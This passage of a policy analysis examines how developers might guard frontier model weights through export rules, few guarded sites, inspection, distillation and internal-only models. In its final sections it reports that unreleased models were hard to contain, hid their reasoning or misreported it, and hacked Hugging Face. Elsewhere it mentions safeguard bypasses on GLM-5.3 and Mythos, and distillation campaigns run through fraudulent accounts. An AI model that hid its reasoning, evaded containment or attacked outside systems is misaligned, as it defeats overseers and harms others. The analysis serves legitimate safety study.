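The rule set standards for sites and restricted which countries they could be in, but it did not limit their number. An American developer could have kept weights in thirty regions outside the embargoed countries if every facility met the guidelines.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in mid-2026 that the department had not formally removed the rule's text. Another firm, Pillsbury, advised exporters of advanced weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

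The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The change also deleted the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The new rule controls chips and their remote use by companies based in China and other embargoed countries, but it doesn't replace the category for weights.

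Export controls on chips may indirectly affect where a model is served. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud provider can still install chips in Singapore to serve a model there. A local company that wants to host the same model has a harder time getting the chips.

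#### The order against Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department tried to control the use of two models directly. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, abroad or in the United States, access to Mythos or Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice. It therefore shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

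A second letter on 26 June lifted the requirement for named organisations using Mythos 5, and for their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and kept the power to bring them back, according to Silicon Sands News' *The Model You Downloaded* (2026).

The order's legal basis is doubtful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that answering a customer's prompt is probably not an export, because the customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Giving someone the weights probably is an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department had long held that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over some kinds of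 remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

If the essay's reading holds, keeping the weights at a few American sites has a legal advantage, because the developer exports nothing when it answers a prompt from Munich and avoids any future control on weights. Under the department's reading, the developer needs a licence to serve the customer in Munich wherever it keeps the weights.

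The June order also weakens the argument that sites in Europe would protect foreign customers from an American shutdown, which is an argument against concentrating the weights in one country. The order applied to Anthropic as a company, and everyone lost access, including Europeans who could normally have their requests processed in Europe.

### Monitoring every use of a model

Keeping weights at a few sites might also help governments check that others are following an agreement on AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make the argument briefly. It runs as follows:

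1. Many possible agreements would govern how companies and states use a model, as well as how they train it.
2. To check this, inspectors have to know about all the inference, on every copy of the model.
3. They can't know this if copies may be running in places nobody has declared.
4. Strong security can keep the weights from leaving a data centre, and inspectors can then watch that data centre closely.

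The security that keeps thieves out would then also give inspectors confidence that they are seeing everything. In their paper, Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips, and the SL5 draft, which Thiergart later led work on, includes a similar measure. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow one to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers but would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the restriction by examining the equipment, without seeing any of the developer's code.

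The number of sites matters because inspectors have to visit each one, where they might count the chips, install cameras and make sure nothing leaves. A team that can do this properly at three sites may manage only occasional visits to thirty. Concentrating the chips also reduces the number of governments that have to cooperate.

A government that wants to cheat is harder to guard against than a thief, because it could let inspectors watch three declared sites while secretly running a fourth copy elsewhere, and the guards at the declared sites would work for it. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for hidden data centres. Tracking chips could limit how much a secret site can do, although a single copy of a model needs only a few machines.

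Later findings on the technical side are fairly encouraging. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, made pessimistic assumptions and still found that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment in new equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, describes a system that could check that a data centre runs only approved models by randomly sampling records the operator has committed to in advance.

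These proposals depend on governments wanting an agreement, and Scher and Thiergart say they assume substantial political will. Most of the methods in their paper also need years of development. The argument holds only for models whose weights have stayed secret, because inspectors can't watch every use of a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3.

Complete monitoring would also worry many customers. A bank that objects to Anthropic reading its prompts would also object to foreign inspectors reading them. Scher and Thiergart discuss ways to confirm facts about what a chip is computing without revealing the computation itself, but these are among the less mature methods.

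### Lost customers, slower updates and a concentrated target

A developer that moved its best model to three guarded sites would lose some customers who need very fast answers, local processing or machines under their own government's control. It could still sell through cloud marketplaces, which brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, because a cloud company can sell access to a model without running it. Amazon, for example, bills customers for Claude Platform on AWS while Anthropic runs the inference. A similar product could forward every request to one of the three sites, and customers who can't send data abroad could keep using older models hosted nearby.

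Competition is a harder objection to answer. Whenever a customer switches to Gemini because of the restrictions, Anthropic loses revenue for taking a precaution that benefits everyone. If Google's weights are just as dangerous and less well guarded, the world may be no safer. A rule covering all frontier developers would remove this problem. Without one, the proposal is most realistic for a model so much better than its rivals that customers will accept worse terms to use it.

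Slower updates would be expensive as well as inconvenient. If engineers found a way to produce 20 per cent more answers from the same chips, but approval for the sealed sites took three months, each site would spend those months producing a sixth less than it could. On a 1 GW campus, that is like leaving about 170 MW of equipment idle.

Delay is more dangerous when the developer has to fix a safeguard. The order against Mythos and Fable reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around their protections, and a developer would want to close such a gap within hours. To make that possible, it could keep some of its filters at the gateway, outside the sealed enclave. Engineers could change these filters without changing anything in the enclave, because a filter that screens prompts and answers doesn't need the main model's weights. Slower changes inside the enclave might even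 make the service more reliable, given that a faulty update spread to Google's regions around the world within seconds in June 2025.

The most serious objection is the risk of sabotage. Brookings warns that a single facility concentrates a lot of value, and that losing it could quickly put a country at a disadvantage. An attacker can stop the chips without reaching them by destroying the cooling, the transformers or the generators. Thick walls, underground halls and air defences are expensive and may not withstand repeated attacks by cheap drones. In *Security*, Thiergart argued that rivals will have more reason to sabotage each other once AI does much of the research, because the side that loses a few weeks might never catch up.

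Three sites in the interior of the United States are still easier to defend than thirty around the world. A developer can rebuild a service if an encrypted copy of the weights survives, but it can't undo a theft. The choice between few sites and many therefore depends partly on whether the developer fears an interruption or a theft more. A company that uses its best model mainly for its own research may fear an interruption almost as much as a theft. A company that mainly sells to the public can prepare for an interruption more easily, by keeping a weaker model ready at ordinary data centres and switching its customers to it if a guarded site goes down.

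## Serving only smaller distilled models to the public

A developer could offer the public only a smaller, weaker model. The largest model would stay at one or a few guarded sites, where staff would use it for research and to produce training data for the smaller one. The smaller model would run in ordinary data centres. The SL5 draft allows this if the developer does not count the smaller model as a covered model.

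The argument for this plan has three premises:

1. The smaller model is less dangerous in a thief's hands.
2. It is good enough to sell.
3. The large model stays protected, both from thieves and from rivals who would copy it by training on its answers.

### How distillation works

Distillation uses one model, called the teacher, to train another, called the student.

1. The developer collects many prompts, such as programming tasks and questions about documents.
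2. The teacher answers each prompt, often several times.
3. Software throws out bad answers, for instance programs that fail their tests.
4. The student works through the remaining answers and predicts each next token. When it gives the teacher's token a low probability, the training program adjusts its weights to raise that probability.
5. The developer trains the student further, adds safeguards and tests it.

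A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next token. If the teacher gives a token probability p and the student gives it q, training reduces the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible tokens, which is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the teacher gives "rose" 70 per cent and "fell" 30 per cent. Outsiders usually get only the written answer, which contains just one of the two words, so their student needs many answers to learn the split.

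A trillion tokens of training data take up about 4 TB as plain text, four times as much as a 1 TB model, so sending them out of a guarded site would require a very loose egress limit. Thiergart and colleagues also count outputs usable for distillation among the assets to protect. The developer would therefore do better to train the student inside the guarded site and take out only its finished weights, on an encrypted disk.

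### Who already does this

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. It is less common for them to withhold the larger model. Meta announced in April 2025 that it had used Behemoth, a model with about two trillion parameters, to train the much smaller Llama 4 Maverick. It released Maverick but not Behemoth. Press reports attributed this to disappointing results, so it isn't a precedent for withholding a model for security reasons.

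*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, comes closer to the full plan. Its fictional company keeps its strongest models for research and sells "mini" versions that cost a tenth as much to run. Chinese spies still steal one of the internal models because the company hasn't secured its data centres well enough.

When a developer does not release an expected large model, outsiders sometimes infer that it is keeping the model private and serving only smaller models distilled from it. After Anthropic did not release the large model it had announced for its Claude 3.5 series, a rumour spread that it had used the model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in January 2025 that any larger model was involved in that training. No large developer appears to have adopted this plan as a stated security policy.

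Anthropic has two tiers of access, but both use much the same model. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Mythos is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model, with guardrails that pass risky security questions to a safer model. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run them without those guardrails, and would probably have most of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos customers. Serving the public a distilled model instead would keep the stronger weights off the public sites.

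### How many months withholding buys

Withholding a model protects the world only until a comparable one is free to download. Several groups have estimated how long that takes by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and Epoch AI used broad indexes of ability. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks, some of which have never been public.

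Two studies looked only at hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI.

| Measurement | Open models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | 3 months |
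| The same | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, from January 2026 | The most capable at each time | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | Leading open models | 4–6 months |
| The same, private benchmarks | Leading open models | 8–10 months |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

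Most of the estimates fall between three and seven months. The higher figures for private benchmarks may be more accurate, since developers can't train for tests they have never seen.

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is closing. In AISI's hacking tests, open models lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by that measure they have caught up somewhat. But on Epoch AI's general measure, the lag grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*.

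All these studies measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer's private model is four months ahead of the best model on sale, and open models are five months behind that one, a thief who took the private model would be about nine months ahead of everyone using open models. Withholding the private model can't protect it for longer than that unless the gap between private and open models grows.

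Claude Mythos Preview provides a rough test of the estimate. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026, and its partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that comparable models had arrived. They had tested GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts.

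#### Small models are further behind

Most of the open models in these comparisons are not small. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, was by far the largest open model when Moonshot announced it, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A distilled model that is cheap to serve would have far fewer parameters.

Epoch AI's index also covers the smaller models that closed developers sell. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 148.7 in March 2026, slightly below the 150.0 of the full GPT-5, which was then seven months old. In April, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The uncertainty ranges for such scores are about ten points wide and often overlap, so the ranking could be wrong, but someone who stole the weights of GPT-5.4 mini clearly wouldn't have gained much over waiting to download Kimi K2.6.

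A fixed gap in points may also represent a shorter lag than it used to. The best score on the index rose by about nine points between August 2025 and April 2026. It then rose by about 15 more by November, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the scale stayed the same, the seven-point gap between GPT-5.4 and its mini version equaled six to seven months of progress at the earlier pace and just over three at the later one.

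#### A model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous

Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws the fixes repaired and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026). It did this even though it was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

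A small model's average score is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with it. The developer would need to test the small model for each dangerous skill, and could leave material about hacking or biology out of the larger model's answers used to train it. Such filtering is harder for hacking than for biology, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs can also find the ones that attackers exploit.

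### Whether customers would buy the smaller model

Developers already sell both large and small models. The table shows Epoch AI's scores and the developers' list prices at launch per million output tokens.

| Model | Score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | $10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 145.6 | $2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 141.0 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | $12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150.9 | $3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | $25 |
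| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.1 | $5 |

The mini, Flash and Haiku models cost a fifth to a quarter as much as the large ones and score between 2.5 and 7 points lower. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scores about eight points higher than GPT-5, which came out more than eight months earlier. A customer who sorts emails may not notice the difference, but one whose agent works alone for hours on a large program probably will, because errors accumulate over a long task.

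Small models sometimes catch up quickly. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 156.3 in May 2026, almost the same as the 156.6 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released three months earlier. If Google had sold only the Flash line, its customers would have been about three months behind on this measure. (Google doesn't publish the sizes of these models, and Flash models are not necessarily small enough to be cheap to steal.)

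A shortage of computing power also favours small models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Small models need less computation per token, so a developer can answer more requests with the same chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, but only if they run on cheap models.

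Nobody outside the companies knows how their revenue divides between large and small models, so we can't tell from these figures how much a developer would lose by selling only the small ones. Competition is the more obvious problem, because a rival could keep selling its largest model, and open models are both capable and cheap. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open model GLM-5.2. In another such comparison, it paid $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open.

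A developer's small model therefore has to be better than free ones in some way, such as quality, reliability or support. If customers pay for it because it is more capable, thieves have the same reason to steal it. The first two premises can both be true only if the small model is better than open models at useful work but no better at dangerous work, or if customers are paying mainly for good service.

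### What rivals can copy from answers

Rivals can also distil a model by becoming its customers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, in breach of its terms. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

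According to Anthropic, the companies wanted more than finished answers from Claude. DeepSeek asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to a completed answer, and to grade other answers against a list of criteria. The grades can serve as rewards when a model learns by trial and error. Other copiers use a model to invent tens of thousands of practice tasks.

The copiers reached Claude through resellers that spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and the partner clouds. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with ordinary ones. To detect this, Anthropic has to compare patterns across all these services, including Bedrock, where it can't see the prompts.

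Limits on outgoing data hardly affect distillation. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the answers would total about 128 GB of plain text. That is about a sixth of the 800 GB sent each day in the earlier example, and the copiers collected their answers over a much longer period. Reducing the number of sites doesn't help either, because copiers receive the answers as normal responses from the service.

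Keeping the large model private would help more, because a rival can't train on answers it never receives. The best model it could learn from would be the developer's small one. Copiers seem to care which model they learn from. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The protection would still be incomplete, because the student has learned from the teacher's answers, and a rival that trains on the student's answers gets some of the teacher's ability. The rival can also train on answers from another developer's large model, if that model is still on sale. If only one company withheld its best model, that company would be harder to copy but might not slow its rivals much.

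It's also unclear how much the copying improved these companies' models. Anthropic says their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gives no measurement of the improvement. It also uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it has long supported. The number of exchanges shows that the companies thought Claude's answers were worth considerable effort, but not how far behind they would have been without them.

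### Why egress limits suit small models poorly

Greenblatt's proposed caps on outgoing data work best for a large model that sends out little text. They work less well for a small public model, which has fewer bytes to steal and sends out more answers.

In the earlier example with ten sites, a thief needed 12.5 days to send out 1,000 GB of weights under a cap of 80 GB a day. If a student model with 100 GB of weights handles the same traffic, the thief needs 1.25 days. If lower prices doubled the traffic, and the cap doubled with it, the theft would take 15 hours.

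The large model's site benefits because, if only staff use the model, the cap can be low enough that stealing it would again take about 1,000 days. The developer can accept loose caps on the student if losing it would do little harm. The choice is harder if the student is small and heavily used but still much better than any open model. Such a model would need the guards, confidential computing and careful choice of operators that the two-tier plan was meant to make unnecessary.

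### Drafting nearby and checking centrally

Customers could get more of the large model's ability if the two models worked together. A small model near the user would draft text, and the large one at a guarded site would check it. This is speculative decoding, which engineers normally use inside a single data centre, stretched over a long distance. It works like this:

1. The small model drafts several tokens, say five.
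2. The large model checks all five in one pass, which takes about as long as writing one token.
3. It accepts the tokens up to the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own choice. If it accepts all five, it adds a sixth.
4. The small model continues from there.

With the standard rule for accepting tokens, the output has exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone. Google researchers introduced the method in 2022 and measured speed-ups of two to three times with both models in one place.

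Separating the models changes the result, because every round of drafting and checking needs a trip to the guarded site and back. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small one drafts k tokens at a time, a round yields on average:

tokens per round = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

If the small model drafts five tokens and each has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, each pass of the large model yields about 3.7 tokens on average. The table assumes that the large model takes 15 ms per pass and the small one 2 ms per token. The large model is in Virginia, and the round-trip times to Frankfurt and Tokyo are Microsoft's.

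| Drafting | Both in Virginia | Small model in Frankfurt | Small model in Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, 80% accepted | 148 tokens/s | 31 tokens/s | 19 tokens/s |
| 20 tokens, 95% accepted | 240 tokens/s | 89 tokens/s | 60 tokens/s |

The large model working alone would write about 67 tokens a second and send them to either city after a single initial delay. In the first row, drafting in Tokyo is therefore more than three times slower than not drafting. Drafting from a distance is worthwhile only if the two models nearly always agree, in which case the customer may not need the large model.

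Engineers can hide some of the delay by letting the small model keep drafting while it waits for the large one. Martin and Dogar's WANSpec keeps a spare drafting model beside the large model, for use when the distant drafting model would slow it down. In their tests, this avoided longer delays and cut the drafting work at busy sites by more than half. WANSpec saves scarce chips but does little to speed up answers.

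The small model would need far fewer round trips to the large one if it wrote a complete answer and sent it once for correction, or if it answered easy questions itself and passed on only the hard ones. Sending a draft from Tokyo for correction would add about a sixth of a second for the round trip, plus the time the large model takes to read and correct it.

Central checking also reduces the data leaving the guarded site. In the five-token version, the site has to send only the number of accepted tokens and one token of its own. That is roughly 20 bits for 3.7 tokens, about a sixth of the size of plain text. But customers would still receive the large model's corrections, and a rival could train on them, so this variant protects better against theft of the weights than against distillation.

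### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A stricter variant gives customers no access to the strongest model, even for corrections. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

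Their main concern was whether anyone could control the models. Sources told Mills that the strongest models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Guarding a site may prevent theft without making such a model obey the staff there.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed the proposal more directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model for more security work.

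Past incidents support Anthropic's point. Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. Withholding those models from customers did not prevent them from doing harm outside their developers. An internal model may be riskier in some ways, because staff may give it access to the developer's own code and computers.

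Internal use makes the weights easier to protect. The developer needs fewer replicas, no cloud partner has to hold a copy, and the egress limit can be very low. The developer could still earn money from the model's work. Mills reports that some people favour selling products for particular fields, such as science or office work, without giving outsiders access to the underlying model. For example, a drug company could pay for a list of promising molecules, and it would learn much less about the model than if it could query the model freely.

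#### The gap between developers and everyone else

Withholding the best models widens the gap between what the developers have and what everyone else can use. Access to Mythos Preview already favoured big companies, and a small hospital with its own software was unlikely to be invited. The consortium that could use the model included Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*.

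Saxe objects in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that restrictions on Mythos denied defenders the best model just as attackers were getting open models nearly as good. The objection is strongest for defenders outside the consortium, since those inside it found thousands of flaws before comparable open models appeared. But their head start helps only if people install the fixes in time, and Epoch AI's Firefox test shows that the fixes can guide an attacker. In October 2026, a wave of serious vulnerabilities led Lambert (2026) to reconsider in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* how dangerous open models are.

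The gap could also keep widening if a developer's internal model does much of the research for the next one, because the developer would then advance faster than customers who have only the distilled version. If such research also earns the developer more than serving customers does, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, the developer would have less reason to release a model close to its best, and rivals would have more reason to steal the best one.

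Outsiders would also lose track of what the strongest models can do. Most measurements of the gap between open and closed models depend on testing models that are on sale. If the strongest are never sold, the published gap will be small however large the real one is. A developer could let government testers and independent researchers use the withheld model at the guarded site, without making another copy of the weights. The testers and researchers would need enough time and freedom to test it properly, and permission to publish at least its general level of ability.
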